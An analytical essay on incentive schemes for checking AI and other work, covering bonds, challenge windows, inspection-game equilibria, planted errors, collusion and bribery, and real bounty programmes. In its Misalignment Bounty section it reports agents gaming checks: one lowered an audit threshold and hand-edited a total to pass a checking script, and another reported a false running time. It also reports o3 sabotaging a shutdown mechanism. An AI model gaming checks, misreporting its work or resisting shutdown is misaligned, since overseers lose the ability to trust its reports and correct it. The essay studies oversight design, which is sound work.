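Applying the agent score difference takes some care, because market making doesn't assign anyone a side. One way is to fix the predictor's opening forecast. Suppose the correct answer is "yes". The experimenters set the opening forecast at 0.9 in one run and at 0.1 in the other, and let the trained adversary argue from there. If the judge ends up giving "yes" a probability of $v$ in both runs, the difference between the predictor's two logarithmic scores is

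$$(2v-1)\log 9.$$

This is about +1.32 if the judge settles on 0.8 and −0.44 if the judge settles on 0.4. The predictor therefore gains from telling the truth only if the judge ends up on the correct side of 0.5. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note a similar link for debates where both sides speak at the same time, in which case their measure is equivalent to the judge's score.

The two runs would also show whether the forecast influences the verdict. If the judge ends at 0.9 after the first opening forecast and at 0.1 after the second, both forecasts come true and score equally well, so the predictor gains nothing from being truthful. Hubinger wants a myopic predictor to avoid this kind of steering, and a test that ran each question only once could miss it.

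For the adversary, the experimenters could compare the reward for its best honest argument with the reward for its best misleading one. The difference alone isn't enough, because it would be zero after successful training, when neither argument should move the forecast. They would also need to check whether the reward for misleading arguments falls towards zero on new questions as training proceeds. The adversary must be free to lie in this test, and it should learn from its rewards, because training might produce misleading arguments that a model wouldn't give if it were only prompted to mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their own results depend on how well current models can imitate dishonest behaviour.

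The experimenters could test whether the adversary helps by training a second predictor on the verdicts of a judge who hears no arguments. If the second predictor's first forecasts on new questions were as accurate as the original predictor's, the adversary would have added work without improving the answers.

Averages could still hide a dangerous failure. If the agent score difference is +1 on 99 audits and −2 on the last, the average is 0.97, even though the scheme strongly rewards a false report on the last program. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well, because a single piece of vulnerable code could let an AI system copy itself out of the developers' control.

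## How an open challenge with a bounty works

In an open challenge, a result stands unless somebody objects, so the method depends on people or AI agents looking for errors. Shi and Joo try to give them a reason to look by putting deposits at stake.

### From task to settlement

For the audit of the payments program, their protocol would run as follows.

1. The company publishes the task: what it wants to know, the code to examine, and the rules for doing and checking the work.
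2. Agents that want the job offer a bond. The job goes to the first agent that posts the required amount, or to one drawn at random from those that qualify. The network locks the bond.
3. The worker publishes its result, "no serious fault", with the evidence for it.
4. A challenge window opens, with a length fixed by the rules of the task. If nobody files a valid challenge in time, the result becomes final and the worker gets its bond back.
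5. A challenger who disagrees posts a bond too and submits its case, such as an input that withdraws the same money twice.
6. The network picks a judge or a panel of judges, who also have bonds at stake. Panel members commit to their votes in secret and reveal them afterwards, so they can't copy each other.
7. The ruling then has a challenge window of its own. Anyone can appeal against it, in which case a new judge decides. The process ends when a result or a ruling gets through a window unopposed.
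8. If the worker loses, it forfeits its bond and the challenger collects a reward. If the challenger loses, it forfeits its own bond. A judge whose ruling falls on appeal loses money as well.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar procedure in which the agent that delegated the work can dispute the result. The worker's stake is held in escrow for a fixed period, during which the delegating agent can open a dispute by posting a bond of the same size. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. An error found after that period still lowers the worker's reputation score, so a worker that wants future jobs has a reason to fix it.

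### Is correct work an equilibrium?

Shi and Joo claim that correct work is a Nash equilibrium of their protocol if every bond $B$ satisfies

$$B > \frac{F}{P_e},$$

where $F$ is the cost of a challenge and $P_e$ is the estimated probability that the result contains an error. If checking the audit costs 10 and there is a 5% chance of an error, the bond has to exceed 200. A challenger who would win the bond then expects more than $0.05\times 200 = 10$ from checking, which covers the cost.

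But if the claim is true and workers always submit correct results, $P_e$ is zero and no finite bond satisfies the condition. Challengers then stop checking and workers start skimming, as in the earlier example of the sub-agent and the re-tests.

This is hard to see in the argument for the equilibrium because $P_e$ has two meanings there. In the challenger's calculation it is the chance that the result is wrong, but in the worker's calculation it is the chance that someone challenges a wrong result. Either chance can be close to zero while the other is high.

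The condition also leaves out what the worker gains from careless work. Suppose the bond is 450, skimming saves the worker 50, and someone challenges a wrong report 5% of the time. The worker's expected loss is $0.05\times 450 = 22.5$. This is more than the cost of a challenge, as Shi and Joo require, but less than the 50 saved, so the worker still gains by skimming.

Blockchain researchers call the challenger's side of this problem the verifier's dilemma. It affects optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside a blockchain and post the results to it. The results stand unless someone disputes them. According to *One Node, Two Roles* (2026), the dispute window usually lasts a week, and checkers typically earn nothing if there is no error to dispute. *Looking for Attention* (2025) adds that each checker may leave the work to the others.

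### The error rate and the checking rate

Economists and political scientists study this kind of conflict as the inspection game. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), a citizen chooses whether to break the law and an inspector chooses whether to inspect.

To solve the general case, suppose that careless work always leaves an error and a check always finds it. A careless worker gains $g$, but loses that gain and forfeits the bond $B$ if a challenger checks the result. The challenger pays $F$ for each check and collects the bounty $R$ for each error found. Let $q$ be the share of results that challengers check and $e$ the share that contain an error.

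The worker is willing to mix careful and careless work only if carelessness gains it nothing on average:

$$(1-q)g - qB = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad q=\frac{g}{g+B}.$$

The challenger is willing to check some results and skip others only if a check breaks even:

$$eR-F=0, \quad\text{so}\quad e=\frac{F}{R}.$$

With $F=10$, $R=200$, $g=50$ and $B=450$, workers make errors in 5% of their reports and challengers check 10% of the reports. Since 90% of the errors go unchecked, 4.5% of all reports are wrong but still accepted.

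| Change | Error rate | Checking rate | Wrong reports that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Bond raised from 450 to 950 | 5% | 5% | 4.75% |
| Bounty raised from 200 to 400 | 2.5% | 10% | 2.25% |
| Checking cost cut from 10 to 5 | 2.5% | 10% | 2.25% |
| Worker's gain cut from 50 to 25 | 5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The error rate depends only on the bounty and the cost of checking, and the checking rate depends only on the bond and the worker's gain. A larger bond makes workers more careful at first, but challengers then find fewer errors and check less, until workers are as careless as before. Slightly more wrong reports then get through, because workers make as many errors as before and challengers check fewer reports.

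This assumes that the company sets the bounty separately from the bond. In Shi and Joo's formula the challenger wins the worker's whole bond, so $R=B=450$ and the error rate is $10/450$, or about 2.2%. Raising the bond then reduces errors, because it also raises the bounty. This also clarifies their condition. At equilibrium the probability of error is exactly $F/B$, so the bond equals $F/P_e$ rather than exceeding it. If the bond were larger, checking would be profitable, so challengers would check more and workers would make fewer errors until the profit was gone.

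The worker may also gain far more from cheating than the effort it saves. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, concede that no penalty can deter every attacker, because no one can tell from inside the system what a wrong result is worth to someone outside it. If a false audit would let the worker steal 100,000 from the payments program, a bond of 450 deters the worker only if challengers check more than 99.5% of the time.

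Real agents may never settle at these rates. Ishikawa and Fontanari model citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one strategy on each side, and heavy penalties make crime more likely to be the one that disappears. Very light penalties also suppress crime in their simulations, and intermediate penalties suppress it least.

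Their result when inspectors are rare is more worrying for an open challenge with few challengers. If crime starts below the break-even rate $F/R$, everyone in the model ends up a criminal. Inspecting then costs more than it earns, so the few inspectors soon stop and crime spreads unchecked. In the audit example, a programme that began with errors in 2% of reports could lose its challengers before the workers became careless. The collapse is permanent in the model only because agents can't copy a strategy that nobody uses, whereas a company could hire new challengers.

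People in laboratory versions of the game don't follow the formula exactly either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but also deterred offenders more than predicted. So a larger bond may help somewhat in practice.

### Planted errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner faced the same problem when they designed TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations from the Ethereum blockchain. They first considered paying people to check results, but a checker could take the money without checking anything. They then considered a bounty for errors, but this motivates checkers only if they have a real chance of finding one. Their solution is to offer the bounty and make sure there are errors to find.

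About once in a thousand tasks, TrueBit forces the worker to submit a wrong answer. The worker first prepares a right answer and a wrong one and publishes a digital fingerprint of each, which fixes the answers without revealing them. A random number then decides which answer the worker must present. The number depends on a secret the worker chose beforehand and on the next block added to the blockchain, so the worker can't predict it and challengers can't work it out. A challenger who reports a forced error wins a jackpot. The worker must then reveal the other answer, so the customer still gets a correct result, and challengers can dispute that answer too.

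Planted errors can make correct work an equilibrium. If 5% of the audit reports contain a planted error worth 200, challengers break even on checks even when workers make no mistakes. Challengers can then keep checking at least 10% of the reports, which is enough to make carelessness unprofitable. Planting errors in slightly more than 5% of the reports makes checking profitable.

This doesn't make checking cheaper. At a rate of $F/R$, the company pays an average of $0.05\times 200=10$ for each report that a challenger checks, which is the cost of the check. The advantage over a wage is that the company pays only challengers who have shown that they looked. Rarer errors need larger prizes, so at TrueBit's rate of one in a thousand, a check that costs 10 requires a jackpot of at least 10,000.

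Teutsch and Reitwießner expect the real cost to be higher still, estimating that customers would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. The jackpots must be large enough to attract at least one checker to every task even though several may share a jackpot, and checkers may demand extra pay because their income is so irregular.

Errors are also harder to plant in an audit than in a computation. Almost any wrong number can serve as a false answer to a sum, but a false audit requires a believable fault in the code. The company might insert one in a copy of the payments program and have the worker leave it out of the report. If planted faults looked different from natural ones, challengers would learn to look only for the planted ones.

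*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops forced errors and jackpots. Its mechanism gives each task to several chosen workers, who must all submit an answer, and starts a dispute if their answers differ. Outsiders can still challenge the result. Nobody can collect a fee for silently agreeing, but the customer pays for the same work several times.

### Paying challengers to look

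Shi and Joo recognise that challengers may ignore tasks where an error seems very unlikely. For these tasks, they suggest subsidised challengers, agents funded to investigate results whether or not they expect a profit.

A subsidy $s$ for each check reduces the challenger's cost to $F-s$, so the error rate falls to $(F-s)/R$. With a subsidy of 4, the error rate in the example drops from 5% to 3%. This works only if the challenger has to check to receive the subsidy. If it collects 4 either way, checking still costs it 10 more than not checking, and the error rate stays at 5%.

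For rollups, several designers have proposed paying "attention nodes", operators who must process the transactions themselves whether or not they ever dispute a result. *Looking for Attention* proposes random tests to check whether they do. These payments create another problem because one operator can register under many names. *One Node, Two Roles* therefore counts how many distinct operators process the transactions independently, rather than how many identities claim to.

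The company could also commit to checking a random share of reports itself, even if the checks never find anything. In the example, any rate above 10% makes careful work the worker's best choice, at a cost of just over 1 per report. The bond matters again here, because the company's checking rate no longer falls when workers behave well. With a bond of 4,950, checking slightly more than 1% of reports would be enough. But the company must keep paying for checks that seem pointless, and must have someone who can do them.

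### Baseless challenges

A bounty also rewards false accusations if the judge sometimes believes them. Suppose the judge wrongly upholds 5% of baseless challenges and the bounty is 200. Filing a claim that costs almost nothing to write then earns 10 on average. If the challenger must also post a bond $C$, the claim is unprofitable only if

$$0.95\,C > 0.05\times 200, \quad\text{so}\quad C>10.5.$$

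*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) finds a related effect in a model of rollup checkers. When checkers have a very small stake, they would almost always rather act at random and accept the occasional penalty than pay for a proper search.

Baseless challenges put a worker at risk even when its result is correct, contrary to Shi and Joo's assumption. One such challenge gives a careful worker a 5% chance of losing its bond. If 20 challengers file separate claims and the judge's mistakes are independent, the worker has a 64% chance of losing at least one claim. Careful workers might demand a much higher fee or stay away.

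Setting the challenger's bond very high is a poor solution because the judge may also reject valid challenges. Suppose the judge rejects 20% of them. With a bond of 10.5, a challenger who has found a real error expects to gain about 158 from reporting it, so the equilibrium error rate rises from 5% to 6.3%. If the challenger had to match the worker's bond of 450, as in the procedure of Tomašev and colleagues, the expected gain would be only $0.8\times 200-0.2\times 450=70$, and the error rate would be 14.3%.

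Shi and Joo calculate the cost of this bond differently. They add $(1-P_e)C$ to the challenger's expected cost, as if the challenger filed every time and lost its bond whenever the result was correct. A challenger who checks first would file only after finding an error, so an honest challenger would lose the bond only if the judge ruled incorrectly.

Appeals are meant to correct such mistakes, but they depend on the same incentives. If an appeal costs 30 and 5% of rulings are wrong, the judge's bond must exceed 600 before anyone can profit, on average, from examining rulings at random. The more reliable the judges are, the larger the bond has to be. A losing party who already knows the ruling is wrong doesn't have to search for the error, so they need less incentive to appeal. Even then, the new judge must be able to see what the first one missed.

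### Several challengers at once

Opening the challenge to everyone may bring in more checkers than the company needs. Suppose checking a report costs each challenger 10, planted and natural errors together affect 20% of reports, and challengers who find the same error share the bounty of 200 equally. The expected bounty is 40 per report, so challengers will keep joining until there are four, each expecting to get back the 10 they spend. Together they spend 40 per report, although any one of them could have found the same errors for 10.

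The extra checks help if a single check can miss the fault. If each of the four has an independent 50% chance of finding it, at least one finds it 94% of the time. The benefit is smaller when the checkers miss the same faults, as copies of one model tend to.

Equal sharing also invites challengers to use false names. A challenger who shares the bounty with one rival gets half, but by filing under two names it would get two thirds. TrueBit prevents this by halving the total payment with each additional challenge:

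$$\text{total payment}=\frac{J}{2^{k-1}}$$

Here $J$ is the full jackpot and $k$ is the number of challenges. With a jackpot of 200 and one rival, a challenger earns 50 by submitting under one name, but only 33 in total by submitting under two.

The same rule gives an attacker a way to drive challengers off. The attacker waits for a forced error and challenges it a hundred times, which reduces the jackpot to practically nothing. Honest challengers who did the work go unrewarded and may leave. The attacker then submits the wrong result it cared about. Teutsch and Reitwießner recommend that checkers choose tasks at random and don't react to such episodes. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that no honest checker picks the attacker's task is then below 1%.

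Agarwal and colleagues expect similar trouble among AI systems that check another system's work. Some might leave the checking to others, and some might raise false alarms because others had done so. They suggest rewarding only complaints that contribute to a correct verdict, but concede that it may be hard to identify those complaints.

### Side deals

A worker can get around the bond by colluding with a challenger. Suppose the worker skims the code and an accomplice is ready to challenge the report before anyone else can. If the accomplice collects the entire bond, the pair only misses out on the 50 the worker hoped to gain, so carelessness is worth trying at any checking rate below 100%.

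TrueBit addresses this by giving challengers at most half of the worker's deposit and preventing the pair from recovering the rest. In the audit example, the accomplice might collect 200 of the 450, so the pair would lose 250. Carelessness would then be unprofitable if honest challengers checked more than $50/300$, or 17%, of the reports. TrueBit also requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot. Without this rule, a worker in Teutsch and Reitwießner's example could deposit 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), challenge its own wrong answer and win 1,000 ether.

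This remedy leaves more room for a different deal, in which the worker pays an honest challenger to keep quiet. Suppose the challenger finds an error and contacts the worker before filing. Reporting the error would earn the challenger 200, while the worker would lose 500, made up of its gain of 50 and its bond of 450. Both therefore do better if the worker pays the challenger between 200 and 500 not to report it. Giving the challenger the whole bond for reporting an error would narrow this range to between 450 and 500, but would bring back the problem of the accomplice.

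Having more challengers makes it harder for the worker to buy their silence. If each wants at least 200, the worker can afford to pay two but not three. The speaker with a half-truth could likewise buy off only a few newcomers. The worker and the challengers also have to trust each other, since a challenger could take the money and file under another name, though Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that cartel members could use smart contracts to enforce their agreements.

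If every challenger who found an error accepted 350 to stay silent, a check would be worth more than it is under the official bounty. The error rate would fall to $10/350$, or 2.9%, because the bribe works like a private fine. But the errors they found would stay in the code, and the company would see only unchallenged reports.

### Errors that nobody can demonstrate

Shi and Joo assume that, for every wrong result, at least one participant can "detect and demonstrate the error at finite cost". In oversight, demonstrating the error is the harder requirement to meet, because the judge may be much less capable than the worker.

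When a challenger disputes the result of a computation in TrueBit, the two sides compare their records of the computation and repeatedly narrow the disagreement until they reach a single step. The judges then carry out that step themselves. This works because each step has exactly one correct outcome, however long the whole computation is.

Some faults in the payments program are almost as easy to show. The judge can run an input that withdraws the same money twice and look at the balance. A challenger might instead argue that the design of the access controls will let an attacker in under conditions nobody can reproduce in a test. If the judge can't follow the argument, finding the fault doesn't help the challenger.

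Suppose the judge upholds only 20% of valid challenges to faults of this kind. With a bounty of 200 and a challenger's bond of 10.5, a valid challenge earns about 32 on average, and the equilibrium error rate is 32%. If the judge upholds fewer than about 10% of valid challenges of this kind, checking doesn't pay even when every report is wrong. A worker responding to these incentives would be careful only about faults that are easy to show.

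Raising the bounty helps only up to a point, because it also makes baseless challenges more profitable. If the judge is no more likely to uphold a valid challenge than a baseless one, no choice of bounty and bond can reward valid challenges without also rewarding baseless ones. Shi and Joo therefore restrict their protocol to tasks whose errors someone can demonstrate at a manageable cost, which excludes some of the work a company would most want help with.

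### Training a worker and an auditor

An AI model has no money to lose, but a penalty during training can serve the same purpose as a bond. Agarwal and colleagues use this idea to train two models together, a worker and an auditor. The worker answers questions and gets a small extra reward for a wrong but persuasive answer. The auditor decides whether to audit the answer. It gains reward for catching a wrong answer and loses reward for each audit and each false alarm.

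Their model is an inspection game, and they present it as one. The probability of a good answer at equilibrium is

$$\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}},$$

where the three quantities are the auditor's reward for a catch, the cost of an audit and the penalty for a false alarm. With values of 200, 10 and 0, it gives 95%, the same as the audit example. The worker's own penalty doesn't appear in the formula.

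The judge may also make mistakes. If the judge condemns 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, the audit rate needed to deter the worker rises from 10% to 13.3%. If the reward for a catch is large enough compared with the penalty for a false alarm, the auditor audits everything, because the chance that the judge will wrongly condemn a good answer is enough to make auditing profitable. With a reward of 200, a 5% chance of such a mistake and audits that cost almost nothing, the auditor does this when the penalty is below 10.5, the same threshold as for baseless challenges.

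Because learning may not settle at the mixed equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. A controller program chooses one of eight sets of rewards, lets the two models adapt to it, and measures their behaviour on separate problems. It scores a correct, unflagged answer at 1, a caught error at 0.5, declining to answer at 0.1 and a missed error at −1.

They tested this on programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as both worker and auditor. The worker wrote a program or declined, and the auditor either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or stayed silent. With the controller, the share of problems the worker answered wrongly fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. That share ended at about 60% under each of two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2% when they trained the worker alone.

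On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming problems, the worker gave wrong answers 56.75% of the time, against 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions, but it solved fewer problems overall because it declined so often. When the researchers forced it to attempt the problems it had declined, 99% of its answers failed, compared with 85% across all the problems. Much of the improvement therefore came from declining problems it would probably have gotten wrong.

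Under one of the fixed sets of rewards, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the worker's improvement, which they say left the auditor with too little to gain. But about 60% of the worker's answers to the held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training, which fits that explanation poorly. The auditor may instead have stayed silent because testing was too risky. It gained 1 for catching a real error, lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, and lost nothing for staying silent about a wrong answer.

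Agarwal and colleagues propose that the judge review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, so that the auditor doesn't stop reporting errors. Neither model would know in advance which answers the judge would review, and the auditor would lose reward for errors it missed. The researchers also warn against recording an answer as correct just because nobody sent it to the judge. The same warning applies to an audit report that nobody challenged.

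The experiment supports the idea that fixed rewards can leave errors unchecked, but each main version had only one training run. The programs also came with reliable tests, so the judge's mistakes had little effect. The roles were fixed, with no outside challengers, duplicated effort or chance to make a deal. A further run paired the 7-billion-parameter worker with a 3-billion-parameter auditor and reached an average score of 0.17, slightly better than the 0.1 for always declining.

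## What bounty programmes have shown in practice

Agarwal and colleagues trained both the worker and the auditor, but none of the bounty programmes that have published figures used its rulings as a reward to train a model. Most of their challengers were people, with or without AI tools. These programmes therefore don't show what an AI worker or challenger would learn from repeated bounties. They do test some of the theory's assumptions: that someone will look for errors, that a judge can rule on each claim cheaply, and that nobody can buy a ruling or wear the judge out.

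### The Misalignment Bounty

From 5 August to 9 September 2025, Palisade Research paid for reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals that their users did not intend. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of the 295 submissions won a prize. One winner received \$1,000, three received \$500 and five received \$250, for a total of \$3,750, or less than \$13 per submission.

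Each contributor sent a prompt, a description and a container, which is an isolated software environment that someone else can run. The organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in the container and logged each step it took. A language model then searched the logs for genuine misalignment. Finally, people analysed the examples and chose the winners.

In one winning entry, which resembles the audit of the payments program, an agent had to audit a list of transactions and get its report past a checking script. The first report found no anomalies and failed the check for flagging too few. The agent then lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000. Because of a bug, the report still gave a total of zero, so the agent changed the total to 5 by hand, and the report scored 100 out of 100. The agent later fixed the bug but never restored the threshold. It declined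 to answer an automated question from the organisers about how it had done the work.

A judge can confirm all of this from the log without knowing how to audit, so such claims are easy to check. Deciding which entries deserved a prize took more judgement, because the eight criteria included novelty, a threat that non-experts could grasp, and the potential to go viral. A submission could show real misbehaviour and still lose, so the 3% award rate is not the share of claims that were true.

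The contributors also designed the situations in which the agents misbehaved. In another winning entry, the scoring script rewarded a large gap between two programs' running times and contained a comment that it was flawed. The agent reported 5.21 seconds for a program that had taken 0.7. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that contributors could keep refining an entry until it met the criteria, which is different from finding misbehaviour in ordinary use. They also did not try variations of the prompts. The nine cases show that agents can behave this way but not how often they do. For comparison, in an earlier experiment that they cite, o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in seven of 100 runs of one test.

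This limitation matters less for an open challenge to a report of "no serious fault", because a single working exploit refutes the report, however hard it was to find. It would matter if the company used bounty claims to estimate how often its sub-agents cut corners.

The programme supports the assumption that someone will look, even for small prizes. A much larger fund doesn't necessarily attract proportionately more entries. On the day the Misalignment Bounty opened, OpenAI launched a contest to find problems in its model gpt-oss-20b, with prizes totalling \$500,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that over 5,900 people took part and that the ranking had more than 600 places. OpenAI's fund was 133 times larger than the Misalignment Bounty's, but its contest drew only about twice as many entries. The comparison is rough,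 since OpenAI's contestants worked in teams that could each submit only one entry.

### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has paid people to get past its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop its model Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main target was a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the filters consistently. If the programme is treated as an open challenge, the claim in dispute was that no such method worked.

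The first stage was by invitation. VentureBeat reports that nearly 185 participants spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months trying to win a \$15,000 reward. According to MediaPost, Anthropic said the system had held. Under the rules of an open challenge, the result would then have become final.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four teams \$55,000.

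The two stages are not a controlled comparison, because Anthropic describes the system in the first one as a prototype. But a rough calculation shows how little the first stage could prove. Suppose each participant in both stages had the same 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that all 185 people in the first stage would fail is then

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{339}\right)^{185}\approx 0.58.$$

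So even if the filters were equally weak in both stages, the first stage would more likely than not have found nothing. A company that hears no objection to its code audit is in a similar position, and it usually won't know how many people checked it.

Anthropic advertised \$20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and \$10,000 for the first participant to pass every level with different jailbreaks. It paid \$55,000 in total, \$25,000 more than those two prizes combined. HackerOne doesn't say who graded the attempts, but one of the awards must have taken some discretion, since it went to a "borderline-universal" jailbreak.

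Challengers can't always count on generous treatment, because the company that pays may also be the judge, and upholding a claim means admitting that its own safeguard failed. OpenAI sorts the submissions to its public Safety Bug Bounty itself. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also decides whether to pay and how much, up to \$7,500.

Outsiders have little chance to check such decisions. Participants in Anthropic's standing programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic forbids them to publish a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological risks into a permanent private programme, also under a non-disclosure agreement, and raised the top reward from \$25,000 to \$50,000. The companies have a good reason for secrecy, since someone could misuse a published method, but it also means that nobody outside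 them can count the valid claims they reject.

### Why curl stopped paying

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainers started a bounty for security faults in April 2019 with the help of HackerOne, and judged the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the programme would stop on 31 January 2026. He called the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

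The problem was the number of bad reports, many of them written by language models. etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* describes the vast majority of the AI-generated reports as nonsense and says maintainers need a long time to recognise this. Stenberg told the site that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown". According to the project's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty created "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

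The calculations in the previous section don't include the judge's time. Suppose curl's maintainers need two hours to rule on a report. If one report in five describes a real fault, they spend ten hours for each fault they confirm. If bad reports multiply until only one in fifty is real, they spend 100 hours. The project pays out the same amount in bounties either way, so the extra hours wouldn't appear in its accounts.

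Filing a bad report, like making any baseless challenge that requires no bond, can be profitable even if the judge rarely accepts one. A language model makes bad reports easier to write and may make false claims look more plausible, but maintainers still have to read the code to check them.

AI tools can also help with this work. Stenberg says he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for using AI, thought ending the payments was a great idea, according to etn.se. The maintainers still want valid reports, but they no longer pay for them, and they threaten to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste their time.

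The threat of a ban discourages invalid reports as a bond would, but less effectively, because a banned reporter can often return under a new name. A refundable deposit would be harder to avoid, though it might also put off volunteers with valid reports.

The Misalignment Bounty reduced the work of judging by requiring submissions that the organisers could run. A software project could likewise require a working demonstration of each reported fault. This would rule out reports of faults that don't exist, but the maintainers would still have to decide whether the behaviour was a security problem.

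### Disputes on Polymarket

Polymarket, where people bet on real-world events, uses the optimistic oracle of UMA, a blockchain protocol, to establish what happened. The oracle closely resembles Shi and Joo's procedure, with a proposed outcome in place of a worker's result. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the challenge window lasts between two hours and two days. Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* puts the bond for a dispute at \$750.

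A first dispute usually sends the question back for a new proposal. If someone disputes the new proposal too, UMA token holders vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. They vote in secret, like Shi and Joo's panels, and those who vote against the winning outcome lose some of their tokens.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the record up to the end of November 2025, which contains 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, a dispute rate of 1%. In 253 cases, someone disputed a question that had already gone back for a new proposal. These repeat disputes took a median of 2.8 to 3.7 days to settle, depending on the version of Polymarket's software. According to Webull, Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote.

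The judge is rarely needed, as the designers hoped. But a low dispute rate could mean either that the proposals are nearly always right or that people miss the wrong ones. Nechepurenko found that, in the newest version, more than 99.7% of settled first proposals matched the final outcome in each month from September to November 2025. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because an undisputed proposal automatically becomes the final outcome. Nechepurenko likewise warns against reading the figure as an accuracy rate. Planted errors, like those in TrueBit, would better measure how many errors the challengers catch.

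There is some reason to think people do check the outcomes. Anyone who has bet on the correct outcome loses money if a wrong one stands, which can be a far stronger motive than a bounty. In November 2025, 39 blockchain addresses filed the 64 disputes in the newest version, though one person can own several addresses. A code audit has no crowd of bettors watching it, so a similar scheme for audits might attract much less scrutiny.

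Restricting who may propose an outcome might also reduce disputes. The newest version uses a form of the oracle that OpenZeppelin says can restrict proposals to approved proposers. In that version, 0.26% of first proposals were disputed, compared with 2.6% in an earlier version. But Nechepurenko couldn't establish which questions had used this restriction, so it may not explain the lower rate.

### A ruling on a bitcoin sale

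In one market, traders bet on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* reports that traders challenged two proposed answers of "No", which sent the question to a vote. By then, trading in the market had passed \$60 million.

The difficulty was deciding what counted as an answer. According to Blockport, one trader read a regulatory filing by the company while betting was still open and put \$527,000 on "Yes". Polymarket then clarified that confirmations from outside the specified period would not count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power went to "No".

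A \$750 bond doesn't deter that trader, because filing a dispute would be worthwhile if it had even a 1 in 700 chance of saving the \$527,000. The low bond makes it easy to challenge a wrong outcome, but it does little to stop someone with a large bet from challenging a correct one.

The lopsided vote doesn't prove that the ruling was right either. As DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* points out, UMA rewards voters for siding with the winning outcome, which in practice can mean following the largest bloc. A voter who privately favours "Yes" but expects "No" to win does better by voting "No". Much like the predictor in market making, the voters earn their reward by forecasting a verdict, except that here their forecasts also make up the verdict.

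### Judges with a stake in the outcome

UMA's designers wanted it to cost more to buy control of the vote than anyone could gain from a false outcome. But voters who have bet on the question may already have a reason to vote for a false outcome without being bribed. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

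Barron's (2026) found a higher rate in a random sample of 50 questions that UMA voters had settled over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the question, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. The votes therefore can't be treated as independent of the bets, but this doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely believes in an outcome would both bet on it and vote for it.

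A voter known as "Scout" admitted to the Journal that he regularly voted on questions he had bet on, arguing that people without a conflict of interest wouldn't know enough to judge. He has a point about knowledge. A company choosing a judge for a code audit could face the same trade-off, since the people who understand the code best may have written it.

The voters' workload is also growing. Chepkova reports that by mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration that year, more than in all of 2025.

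Language models might take over some of this work. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models with web search on 259 disputed and settled markets. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA's final outcome 89.6% of the time, and the worst agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each ruling, but the models may still have used later reports. Agreement with UMA is also a doubtful standard because the voters may have had bets of their own, so DeepSeek could have been right in some of the roughly 10% of cases where it disagreed with the vote.

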